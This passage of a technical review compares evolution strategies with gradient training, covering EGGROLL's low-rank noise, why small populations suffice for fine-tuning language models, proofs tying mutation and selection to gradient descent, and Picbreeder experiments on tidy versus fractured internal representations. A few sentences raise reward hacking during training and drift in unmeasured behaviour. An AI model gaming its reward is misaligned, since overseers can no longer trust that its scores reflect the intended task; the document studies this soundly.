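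Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a method called EGGROLL that uses simpler noise. In its most economical form, the program draws one random number for each row of a weight matrix and one for each column, and multiplies them to get the noise for each entry. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns then needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. If a is the list for the rows and b the list for the columns, the noisy layer computes

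(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx)

All the copies share Wx, the part that takes the most computation. The correction takes two short calculations, one to get the number bᵀx and one to multiply it by a. Such noise has rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same list, b. Noise of a higher rank r is the sum of r such products, divided by √r. The final update can still change the matrix in any way, because it combines the noise of many copies.

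Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL trains a hundred times as fast as ordinary noise does at large population sizes, and reaches up to 91% of the speed at which a processor can run a model without training it. They timed a simple linear model of width 8,192 on one processor, with the noise generated in advance. The figures therefore measure how many copies the processor can test in a given time, and a whole training run may speed up less. The simpler noise did not seem to harm learning. On 16 reinforcement learning tasks, EGGROLL did better than the 2017 method on seven, about as well on seven, and worse on two.

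The speed allowed far larger populations. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights with up to 1,048,576 noisy copies per step. They give 1,440 as the largest population in the 2017 work, though Qiu and colleagues attribute populations of 10,000 or more to earlier studies. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model trained with backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. The two models had different designs, and the evolved one took about 180 times as much processor time, so the result does not make evolution a competitive way to train a language model from scratch. It does show that evolution can train one if the population is large, since the model did much worse with only two copies per step.

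Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that with low-rank noise, the average update does not exactly follow the gradient of the smoothed score and may not be the gradient of any score. They constructed a function where rank-one noise pushes the weights away from a maximum, while rank-two noise draws them back to it. This happens only if the score curves in complicated ways over the distance the noise covers. On any quadratic score, such as −(w − 3)², the average update equals the true gradient at every rank.

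Low-rank noise makes the estimate only slightly less accurate for large models. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the variance of the estimate is proportional to mn + 1 with ordinary noise and to mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r with rank-r noise. When m and n are both 4,096, rank-one noise increases the variance by only 0.098%. In Kaya and Hashemi's experiments on language models, raising the rank from one to eight did not reliably improve results and made each step 12–25% slower.

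They also proposed a variant, LOO-ROLL, that drops mirrored pairs and compares each copy's score with the average of the others. With the same number of tests, this halves the squared error of the estimate. In the same amount of time, it improved accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14.1 percentage points for a model with eight billion weights. But when both methods ran the same number of tests, 13 of 14 comparisons showed no clear difference. The improvement came from making more updates in the time available, and the more accurate estimates seem to have helped very little.

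The noise scale mattered much more than the rank. When Kaya and Hashemi raised σ from 0.001 to 0.004, the mean reward fell by 70–100% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Noise can also be too small. Dailey and colleagues found that a model made much less progress on Sudoku with σ at 0.0001 or 0.00025 than at 0.001, because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions. If reward hacking depends on the noise scale, as Qiu and colleagues' explanation implies, an experiment on language models may be able to show it only within a narrow range of σ.

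### Why a small population can be enough

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning depends on few directions in the space of weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small set of numbers could fine-tune common language models about as well as adjusting every weight. Each number moves many weights together in a fixed pattern. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme result by Morris and colleagues, in which a model learned a mathematical reasoning task through changes to only 13 parameters.

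Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to evolution strategies in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. They propose that the reward changes sharply along a few "stiff" directions and hardly at all along the rest, which they call flat, and that the number of stiff directions does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. If only two directions matter, random noise has an even chance of pointing the right way along each, so a quarter of all copies move the right way along both. That fraction is the same whether the model has a million weights or seven billion.

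To test this, Liang and colleagues made 240 noisy copies of each of several Qwen models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and scored the copies on three sets of questions. They then calculated how much the best of N random copies would improve on the original. The improvement levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies, and larger models did not need more. This is good evidence that the required population does not grow with the number of weights. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because they did not measure the curvature directly. The levelling off is also unsurprising, since the best of a random sample improves more slowly as the sample grows.

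The test also assumes that progress depends on finding a better copy, but Dailey and colleagues' models kept improving without one. They attribute this to the way averaging cancels random movement, and approximate the expected gain from one step as

gain ≈ G − α²C/(2N)

where G is the gain from moving along the gradient, C is the curvature added up over all directions, α is the learning rate and N is the population. G does not depend on N. Once N is large enough to make the second term small, more copies add almost nothing. On Sudoku, the measured gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies. LOO-ROLL's results fit this account, since halving the error of an estimate that is already good enough should change little.

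The two accounts differ on what the copies are for, but both hold only if most directions are nearly flat. Dailey and colleagues calculate that, with seven billion weights and 30 copies, each step moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as along the gradient. If even a modest share of those directions curved sharply, C would be enormous and the model would get worse.

Not every model needs thirty copies. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies and kept improving with 32 or 64, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about as well with 16 as with 64. The smallest model needed the largest population, which is the opposite of what the objection about dimension predicts. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*,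 trace part of the need for more copies to z-scores. With two copies, z-scores turn any difference into +1 and −1, so a lucky answer to one question counts as much as a large improvement. Without z-scores, two copies were enough to improve several models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

Small populations also seem to depend on pretraining. *Neural Thickets* suggests that pretraining leaves a model in a broad region where most changes to the weights do little harm, and that the few directions relevant to a task lie within it. A network with random weights doesn't start in such a region, which would explain why Sarkar and colleagues needed so many copies to train a language model from scratch.

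In all of this work, a direction is flat if moving along it does not change the training reward. Moving along it could still affect behaviour that the reward does not measure. A model fine-tuned on Sudoku drifts far in directions that do not affect its Sudoku score, and some of these might change how it answers a medical question. Liang and colleagues found that such drift can eventually damage even the trained task. The reward rose, peaked and then fell as random movement built up. They saw the same rise and fall with GRPO, so the problem is not confined to evolution strategies.

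## When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

An evolution strategy estimates a gradient by design. A program that only mutates a network and keeps or rejects the result also follows the gradient on average, if its mutations are small enough. Where this holds, evolution and gradient training head towards the same solutions. Several proofs make the connection precise under assumptions that only some evolutionary methods meet.

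### Keeping and rejecting mutations

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies what is arguably the simplest form of neuroevolution, with one network and no population. At each step the program mutates the network by adding to each weight a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It then calculates the change in the loss U, which measures the network's error. If the loss falls, the program keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise returns to the old weights. A larger β means stricter selection. Physicists have used this rule, called the Metropolis rule, since the 1950s to simulate particles.

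A network with one weight shows where the gradient comes from. Suppose its loss rises with a slope of 1 as the weight increases, β = 1, and the mutation is either +0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability. The program always keeps −0.1, because it lowers the loss. It keeps +0.1 with probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. The average movement is (−0.1 + 0.0905)/2, or about −0.0048. If the slope were 2, the program would keep +0.1 only 81.9% of the time, and the average movement would be −0.0091, almost twice as far. Gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope, so at a fixed learning rate it would move exactly twice as far.

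For any number of weights, Whitelam and colleagues derive

average change in the weights per step = −(βσ²/2)∇U

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The derivation treats the loss as linear over the length of a mutation and replaces e^(−βΔU) with 1 − βΔU. Both approximations are accurate only if the mutations are small. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, but it requires the loss to be a fixed function of the weights.

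They also analyse a stricter rule that rejects every mutation that raises the loss. In the example, the weight then moves by −0.1 half the time and otherwise stays put, so it moves by −0.05 on average, however steep the slope is. With many weights, the average step points in the direction of steepest descent, and its length is about 0.4σ regardless of steepness.

A single run is much noisier than these averages. Under the strict rule, the random part of each weight's movement has a variance of σ²/2 per step. In a network with 7,489 weights, the largest that Whitelam and colleagues tested, this adds up to a random movement of about 61σ per step, some 150 times the average progress. Progress grows in proportion to the number of steps, and random movement grows only with the square root of that number, so on a constant slope progress would equal the random movement after about 23,500 steps.

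The experiments agree with the theory. A network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent from the same starting weights. For a larger network with eight hidden layers, averaging 100 runs gave nearly the same weights as gradient descent. The mutations were tiny, with σ at about 0.0000025 in the small network. When Whitelam and colleagues made the mutations in the larger network 1,000 times bigger, the two no longer matched. Networks can still learn with mutations too large for the proof to apply, but not by gradient descent.

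Whitelam and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore behave the same on new data. This holds for the average of many runs, but a developer uses one network from one run. If different runs end at different solutions, their average may not be a solution. The match also weakens over time. With the Metropolis rule, a long enough run would visit every region of weight space, spending most of its time where the loss is low, whereas gradient descent stops at a minimum.

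### Natural selection as a gradient method

A similar argument applies to a simple model of natural selection. A parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two survives to become the next parent. The fitter one is more likely to survive, and its advantage grows with the difference in fitness. As the mutations shrink towards zero, the average direction of the surviving mutations becomes exactly the direction of the fitness gradient. The proof requires six assumptions, none of which is entirely true of living things:

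1. **Fixed fitness.** A genome's fitness depends on the genome alone and never changes.
2. **A continuous genome of fixed length.** The weights of a network with fixed wiring fit this description, but DNA does not.
3. **Symmetric mutations.** A mutation is equally likely in every direction. Otherwise the average step leans towards the more common mutations.
4. **Vanishing mutations.** A mutation of any real size responds to the curvature of the fitness function as well as its slope.
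5. **A tiny population.** There is only one parent and its two offspring. A larger population also works if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises.
6. **No recombination.** Each offspring has a single parent.

The last two assumptions are both unnecessary if genes eventually mix throughout a large population. Every mutation then ends up in all the genomes or in none. Each mutation that spreads is a small step that follows the gradient on average, so the sum of these steps does too. This version also requires mutations too small to affect one another's value, and a population that never splits into species.

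In the 1970s the biologist Lande derived an equation of this form, in which the change in a population's average traits equals its genetic variation multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) interprets this equation as a learning rule like those used to train neural networks.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives a related result for a large asexual population. If the genomes have a narrow normal distribution with variance V, the average genome moves by V times the gradient of log fitness in each generation, so the variance acts as the learning rate. For example, the descendants of one individual start with a variance of zero, so selection has no differences to act on. If mutation adds a variance of μ² per generation, the next three steps are μ², 2μ² and 3μ² times the gradient. The learning rate keeps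 growing until the population is too spread out for the formula to hold. Grimmer criticises Whitelam and colleagues for borrowing their acceptance rule from physics, where it describes heat rather than heredity. This matters for modelling biology, but an engineer can use any rule that trains a network.

A program can also try many random mutations and keep only the best. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove that the best mutation approaches the gradient step as the number of tries grows and the step size shrinks. However, they calculate that for a network with more than 100 weights, getting within even 30 degrees of the gradient would take an unrealistic number of tries. Learning evidently does not require a good approximation to the gradient, since their program still trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits,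 reaching over 60% accuracy after 800 steps of 20 tries each.

### Whether this is ordinary gradient descent

Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. This method computes each gradient from a small random batch of training examples, so the gradient is noisy too. Kucharavy and colleagues measured the angle between gradients from different batches of four images and found it was most often about 80 degrees, close to perpendicular.

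One good reason not to call the natural-selection model equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is that they set the size of their steps differently. SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on how steep the gradient is. In the selection model, the effective learning rate can change with the steepness, depending on how strongly selection responds to differences in fitness.

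The noise also differs. Suppose each training example pushes two weights either both up or both down, and these pushes cancel out over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent will move the two weights up and down together, while symmetric mutations will move them independently, because selection depends only on overall fitness, which has no slope in either direction.

The gradient's appearance in the proof is also not very surprising. If mutations are equally likely in all directions and too small for curvature to matter, only the gradient can make one direction differ from another. Almost any method that makes small changes and compares scores would pass the same test. But the differences between such methods matter in practice. Adam, a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, is often much faster than the plain version, and the two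 can find solutions with different properties.

A defender of the model can reply that the variety of gradient methods supports it, since many of them change the step size and people still call them gradient descent. Correlated noise would also appear in a more detailed model with a randomly varying environment, because each environment would favour certain combinations of traits, much as each batch favours certain combinations of weights. Some questions, such as whether selecting for a result produces a system that wants that result, may not depend on these details.

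The objection about step size is easier to answer, because the Metropolis rule gives a constant learning rate when mutations are small. The objection about noise is stronger, since the noise in Whitelam and colleagues' result is also independent for each weight. It is less clear how much this matters. Kucharavy and colleagues cite earlier work that found batch noise helps networks do well on new data but its exact distribution matters little.

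For alignment, the noise matters most in flat directions. If changing a weight affects none of the training examples, its gradient is zero for every batch, and plain stochastic gradient descent leaves it alone. Random mutations keep moving it. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) calculates the result for an evolution strategy when the true reward is the same everywhere and the scores differ only by chance. After T steps with N copies, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

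α²Td/N

where α is the learning rate and d the number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights drifts about three times as far. The proofs therefore establish a common average direction, but the networks themselves can still differ.

### When the mutations are not tiny

Larger mutations change even the average direction, because an evolution strategy's averaging blurs the score more as σ grows. For smooth scores, *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) states that the blurred gradient differs from the true one by an amount on the order of σ². For example, the score w³ has a slope of 3 at w = 1, while its blurred version has a slope of 3 + 3σ², which is 3.03 if σ is 0.1 and 6 if σ is 1.

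Blurring can also change which solution is best. Take a peak with the shape of a normal distribution, so that the score at a distance x from the top is h·e^(−x²/2w²), where h is the height and w the width. Averaging over noise gives a peak of the same shape that is lower and wider. Its new height is

h·w/√(w² + σ²)

The table compares a high, narrow peak with a lower, broad one.

| Noise scale σ | Height 10, width 0.1 | Height 5, width 2 |
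|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The two peaks are equally high when σ is about 0.17. At larger σ, the broad peak is the better solution for an evolution strategy, even though the narrow one has twice the true score. The method may not find the broad peak, because it still climbs from wherever it starts.

The effect is much larger with many weights, because the peak's height shrinks by the same factor again for each direction in which the peak is narrow. A peak ten times as wide as σ in every direction loses 0.5% of its height in one dimension and over 99% in 1,000 dimensions.

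Sarkar and colleagues prove more generally that if the score is smooth near the current weights, the average update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights, d, grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, the average update can still include a term that depends on how the curvature changes. If σ shrinks more slowly, the average update grows without limit for some smooth scores.

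For seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012. The noise scale of 0.001 that worked well for Sudoku in Dailey and colleagues' experiments is more than 80 times larger. The theorem doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning at this noise scale follows the true gradient, though it describes a limit and gives no exact threshold for a particular model. If the reward depends on only a few directions, as the work on small populations suggests, the update may still be close to the gradient.

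Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, showed the effects of blurring on simple scores with two parameters. They compared an evolution strategy with finite differences, a standard way to estimate a gradient by changing each parameter very slightly and measuring the effect on the score. One score had a peak with a small hole at the top, where the score fell to zero. With σ at 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, because most of its noisy copies landed on the high ground around it. With σ at 0.002, it stopped at the edge, as the finite-difference method did. Training returns the centre of the copies rather than any of the copies themselves, so the solution found with the larger σ would have the lowest possible score.

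Another score had a gap of zero fitness with higher fitness beyond it. An evolution strategy with σ at 0.18 crossed the gap because some copies landed on the far side. The finite-difference method crossed only with momentum, which keeps a search moving in the same direction. Momentum also carried it into the empty area when there was nothing on the other side, which the evolution strategy avoided. On a path that steadily narrowed, the evolution strategy got stuck when σ was large, while the finite-difference method followed the path to the end. These artificial cases show that the methods can reach different solutions, but not how often they do so in real networks.

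Whether evolution strategies are only finite differences is partly a matter of definition. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that with many copies, the update approaches a finite-difference estimate that uses the same random changes. But if these changes are large, the estimate measures the average slope across a region rather than the gradient at its centre.

In Grimmer's model, a normally distributed population also smooths out small irregularities in the score, because it follows the gradient of the logarithm of its average fitness. In 2001 Wilke and colleagues found that digital organisms with high mutation rates evolved to tolerate mutations even though this lowered their maximum fitness, an effect called "survival of the flattest". Lehman and colleagues expect the same effect in algorithms that have high mutation rates and do not copy the best individual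 unchanged. Such and colleagues' genetic algorithm did copy its best network unchanged, so a network on a narrow fitness peak could survive even if most of its offspring scored much worse.

Blurring would make reward hacking less likely if exploits were narrow peaks and intended solutions were broad ones, but the mathematics does not imply this.

### What no equivalence covers

All these proofs describe small steps on a score that does not depend on the rest of the population. Evolution can differ from this in several ways.

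Recombination can make large jumps. Suppose a network's score is the product of two weights, each limited to values between −1 and 1. Parents with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have the best possible score, 1. An offspring that takes one weight from each parent has the worst possible score, −1. The slope near either parent doesn't predict this result. Recombination can also reach a good solution that small steps from either parent would not.

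A population can also split into species, as NEAT's does. Where the score rises in two opposite directions, some members may evolve one way and some the other. The average network then lies between them and may be useless, so an equation for the average no longer describes any network in the population. Gradient training follows one path at a time, although a developer can get some of the same variety by training several networks from different starting weights.

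Fitness can depend on what the rest of the population does, as it did for Karl Sims's competing creatures. If three strategies beat each other as in rock, paper, scissors, each becomes less successful as its rivals adapt, and the population can cycle among them without improving on any fixed score. Novelty search has a similar property, since a behaviour stops being new once others have tried it. The closest equivalent in gradient training is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against versions of itself. Its opponents change as it learns, so self-play is not simple gradient descent on a fixed score either.

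Mutation and selection can still amount to gradient descent in a changing environment, as long as the changes don't depend on the population. Grimmer's result allows fitness to vary at random between generations, as it would for birds born in a desert one year and a swamp the next. The population then follows the gradient of log fitness averaged over environments, much as stochastic gradient descent follows the gradient of the loss averaged over batches. The result doesn't cover POET, because the courses POET adds depend on what its walkers can already do.

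### How close each method comes

In theory, evolution strategies come closest to gradient training when they use small noise and many copies, because they then follow the gradient of the same score. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* shows that if an evolution strategy with mirrored pairs and two-point zeroth-order optimisation, a method from outside evolutionary computing, use the same noise and the raw difference between each pair of scores, their estimators are exactly the same. Under those conditions, it would make no sense to worry about one method and not the other. With larger noise, an evolution strategy follows the gradient of a blurred score, which can have a different best solution.

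Even with very small noise, an evolution strategy matches reinforcement learning exactly only if both optimise the same average. Methods such as GRPO average over random outputs from one set of weights, while Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy averages over random changes to the weights. The two averages can therefore rank models differently, even if both methods estimate their gradients perfectly.

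Kucharavy and colleagues include the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues in the class covered by their theorem, because it tests each mutation separately and never combines parents. But the theorem requires vanishingly small steps, an unlimited number of tries and a search that keeps only the best result, and the Atari experiments met none of these conditions. The algorithm can still improve by small mutations, but the theorem does not show that it will reach the same solutions as gradient training.

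NEAT is much further from gradient descent, because it changes the network's wiring, recombines parents and divides the population into species. In POET, the evolution strategy that trains each walker is close to a gradient method, but none of the proofs cover the process that creates new courses and moves walkers between them. An alignment concern distinct from those raised by gradient descent is therefore most plausible for methods that evolve structure or generate their own tasks, and least plausible for the evolution strategies that researchers now use to fine-tune language models.

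## Experiments on small networks: do evolved solutions differ inside?

Several teams have tested whether evolution and gradient training produce different networks, using networks small enough to examine directly.

### Comparing directions on handwritten digits

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 3,274,634 weights to recognise the MNIST digits. They chose MNIST because backpropagation gives the exact gradient for any batch of images, so they could check the evolution strategy's estimate against it. At each step they computed both gradients on 50 images, using a noise scale of 0.002 for the evolution strategy, and measured the correlation between them. A correlation of 100% means the gradients point the same way, and 0% means they are unrelated.

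With 10,000 noisy copies per step, the average correlation was 3.9%, which means the directions were about 88 degrees apart. By comparison, the exact gradients from two different batches had a correlation of 39%. After 2,000 steps, the network still classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for the same network trained by backpropagation.

To study other population sizes with less computation, Zhang and colleagues imitated the evolution strategy by adding random noise to the exact gradient until the noisy gradient's correlation with the exact one fell to the level they wanted. At a correlation of 3.9%, the imitation's accuracy followed the real evolution strategy's almost exactly throughout training, including most of the small rises and falls. The table shows the imitation's predictions for a longer run.

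| Method | Copies per step | Accuracy after 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 4% correlation | about 10,000 | 98.39% |
| Imitation, 20% correlation | about 274,000 | 98.99% |
| Backpropagation | none | 99.11% |

A fivefold increase in correlation took about 27 times as many copies, as expected if the random error shrinks with the square root of the population. Zhang and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with 28,938 weights, using the evolution strategy itself. It reached about 98.7% accuracy with 10,000 copies and 99% with 50,000.

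At this noise scale, the evolution strategy behaves like gradient training with extra noise, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a different kind of network. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues compared update directions and accuracy, and two equally accurate networks can work differently inside. They also expected noisy reinforcement learning tasks to need a larger σ, which would weaken the resemblance.

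### Adding noise to trained walkers

Lehman and colleagues used noise ten times larger, with σ at 0.02, to train a simulated humanoid to walk. They compared the evolution strategy with the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues and with TRPO, a gradient-based method, using the same network of about 167,000 weights for all three. They took ten walkers from each method with a reward of roughly 6,000, but did not match the amount of training. The genetic algorithm used 62.5 million episodes to reach that reward, while the evolution strategy used one million.

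They then made 1,000 altered versions of each walker by adding random noise to its weights, and tested each one 100 times. A walker's robustness score was the median reward of its altered versions divided by its own reward. A score of 0.5 means the typical altered version earned half as much as the original.

The evolution strategy's walkers were the most robust, followed by TRPO's and then the genetic algorithm's, and the differences were statistically significant. The genetic algorithm had used much smaller mutations (σ = 0.00224) because larger ones destabilised it. But its walkers were less robust than TRPO's even when Lehman and colleagues tested them with only this smaller noise.

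One evolutionary method came first and the other last, so evolution in general doesn't explain the result. The likely cause is that the evolution strategy averages over noisy copies, which the genetic algorithm doesn't do. The test used the same amount of noise that the evolution strategy had trained with, so it mainly confirms that the method achieved its training objective on a realistic task. Weight size could also account for part of the difference, because the same noise tends to disturb a network less if its weights are large, and the robustness score doesn't correct for this.

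It is unclear how much this robustness matters for behaviour. Lehman and colleagues suggest that such networks might also cope better with a noisy environment or an unfamiliar opponent, but did not test either. A walker that tolerates changes to its weights could still fall over on a slippery floor.

### Networks that draw one picture

Neither team examined how the finished networks computed their answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examined this in networks that each draw a single picture.

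These networks are called compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produces the whole image. Drawing the output of each hidden node as an image also shows how the network builds up the final one.

The nodes use functions that make regular patterns easy to produce. For example, a sine function repeats, and a bell-shaped Gaussian function is symmetric. In these networks, a Gaussian node that receives x outputs 0.56 at x = −0.5 and at x = 0.5. If a pattern depends on x only through this node, its left half therefore mirrors its right half.

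People bred CPPNs on Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT produced the next 15 by mutation and sometimes crossover. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue from it. The site had no overall target. One lineage reached a skull after 74 generations, passing through pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

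Kumar and colleagues studied three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first rewrote each as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. Then, for each picture, they used gradient training to teach a network with the same layers and node functions, but random starting weights, to reproduce it. After 100,000 steps the new pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

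The hidden nodes of the two networks look very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end, and separate nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden layers contain irregular patches, and the two halves of the image match only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the gradient-trained skull network distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. In the gradient-trained apple network, a weight that changed the size of the apple also changed the stem.

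"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the disorderly structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the shape of a wing, is split into separate pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. The paper hypothesizes that conventional gradient training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

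The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues trained networks with ReLU, a more common node function, and when they changed groups of weights in random directions instead of one weight at a time. These results make it less likely that the gradient-trained networks contain the same tidy features in a form that is just harder to see. But the evidence comes from three pictures out of thousands, and the researchers judged tidiness by eye.

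The two methods also started from different networks. The evolved skull network started with a few nodes and grew to only 57 connections. The layered version allows a connection between every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers, and gradient training began with random weights on all of them. Kumar and colleagues also tried gradient training on the original sparse wiring, but all three attempts failed to reproduce the skull.

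### Evolution with a fixed target

Picbreeder differs from gradient training in more than its use of mutation. People chose the parents, and they could change their minds about what they wanted. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes an earlier experiment that kept the mutations but replaced the people with a program that scored every candidate by its similarity to a fixed target. The targets were six Picbreeder images, which the experiment tried to evolve again using Picbreeder's own software. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 networks per generation instead of 15.

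| Target | Successful runs | Generations (original) | Connections (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | none (5) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | none (90) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | none (74) | none (57) |

The numbers for successful runs are averages, and those in brackets describe the original Picbreeder networks. Even when evolution reached the target, the network was much larger than the original. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the scoring, which rewards any small patch that makes the picture look more like the target, so the network becomes a collection of patches. The scoring also penalises the early pictures that led to the eye or the skull, because they looked nothing like the final image.

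This is the most important evidence against crediting mutation for the tidy networks. The same kind of mutation produced compact networks when people searched without a fixed target, and bloated ones when a program searched for a fixed target. But Woolley and Stanley measured only size, and a large network isn't necessarily fractured. Kumar and colleagues accept the point about mutation, and write that the open-ended style of search may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient training.

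They suggest that the order of discovery is the reason. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, long before any image resembled a skull, and later features were built on top of it. Gradient training optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing favored finding symmetry first.

Picbreeder may also have selected for tidiness more directly. Visitors chose among mutated offspring at every generation, so a network's line would tend to die out if mutations usually ruined its picture. The surviving networks would be those whose pictures changed in ways people found appealing when their weights changed, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues tested. As with the walkers, the networks did best on a test that resembled the process that produced them.

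The experiments lack a comparison with networks trained by gradient descent without a fixed target, for example through a long series of pictures that people choose as they go. If those networks also turned out tidy, mutation would not be needed to produce tidy networks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no established method for this kind of training.

### Follow-ups in 2026

In a follow-up, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the people who chose the parents with AI models that can interpret images. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, with no target image. The models tended to return to the same few ideas, whereas people made larger leaps between one published picture and the next. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) reports that when researchers altered the network of a skull from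 this project, the image changed more smoothly than the gradient-trained skull, though its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred one. This single skull suggests that human choice isn't essential, but it doesn't show whether mutation or open-ended search was responsible, because the project used both.

In another follow-up, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept gradient training but changed the wiring. They reused the wiring of a Picbreeder network in its layered form, gave the remaining weights new random values, and trained them with Adam. The resulting hidden nodes were partly tidy, and many were symmetric. They also started from ordinary dense networks with no evolutionary history, repeatedly removed nodes that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. In one case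 this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its hidden patterns clearer and more symmetric.

To measure tidiness, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score was the share of weights that passed. Networks cut to the same size with three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while networks made with their own method always scored above zero. So it mattered which connections remained, not just how many. Scores also dropped when a network had more or fewer layers than the best number for its picture. The score is crude, because a weight that does almost nothing also passes. Even so, the experiment shows that some of the difference Kumar and colleagues found depends on wiring, and that gradient training can produce part of the tidy structure without mutation.

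A third project, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), tests whether tidy networks are easier to train further. It uses gradient training to teach Picbreeder networks variations of their own pictures, such as a skull with an opening mouth, and measures whether the rest of the picture deteriorates. Four of the five tasks use variations made by changing a single weight in the evolved network. This gives that network an advantage, because one of its weights already makes the required change. The fifth task is a fairer test because it uses a variation of the skull chosen not to fit the network's structure.

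### What tidier networks would mean for inspection

Tidy structure would help people who inspect AI models for dangerous abilities or unintended goals. If a model stored an ability in one place, an inspector who found it could study it or switch it off everywhere. In a fractured model, the inspector might find one copy and miss others that operate in different situations. Switching off an entangled part could also damage something unrelated. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured, entangled structure may partly explain why it is so hard to work out what large models compute.

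Testing a model's outputs can't reveal this internal difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains in causal terms that two networks can agree on everything an observer sees and still respond differently when someone intervenes inside them. The two skull networks are an example. The difference matters when developers modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it.

It is still unknown whether any of this applies to large models. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a CPPN's picture as a metaphor for everything a much larger network could output. But a network that learns only one picture gains little from representing its symmetry, because it can memorise both halves. A language model learns from an enormous number of examples, so reusing one method for many of them could be easier than memorising each one. Kumar and colleagues propose training a network on pictures of many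 skulls to see whether its internal structure becomes tidier, but they did not run that experiment.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate methods for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake. They say that GPT-4 may use a single method, or that more training data may have covered the gaps. If correct answers fit both explanations, researchers would have to examine the model's internals to tell which is right.

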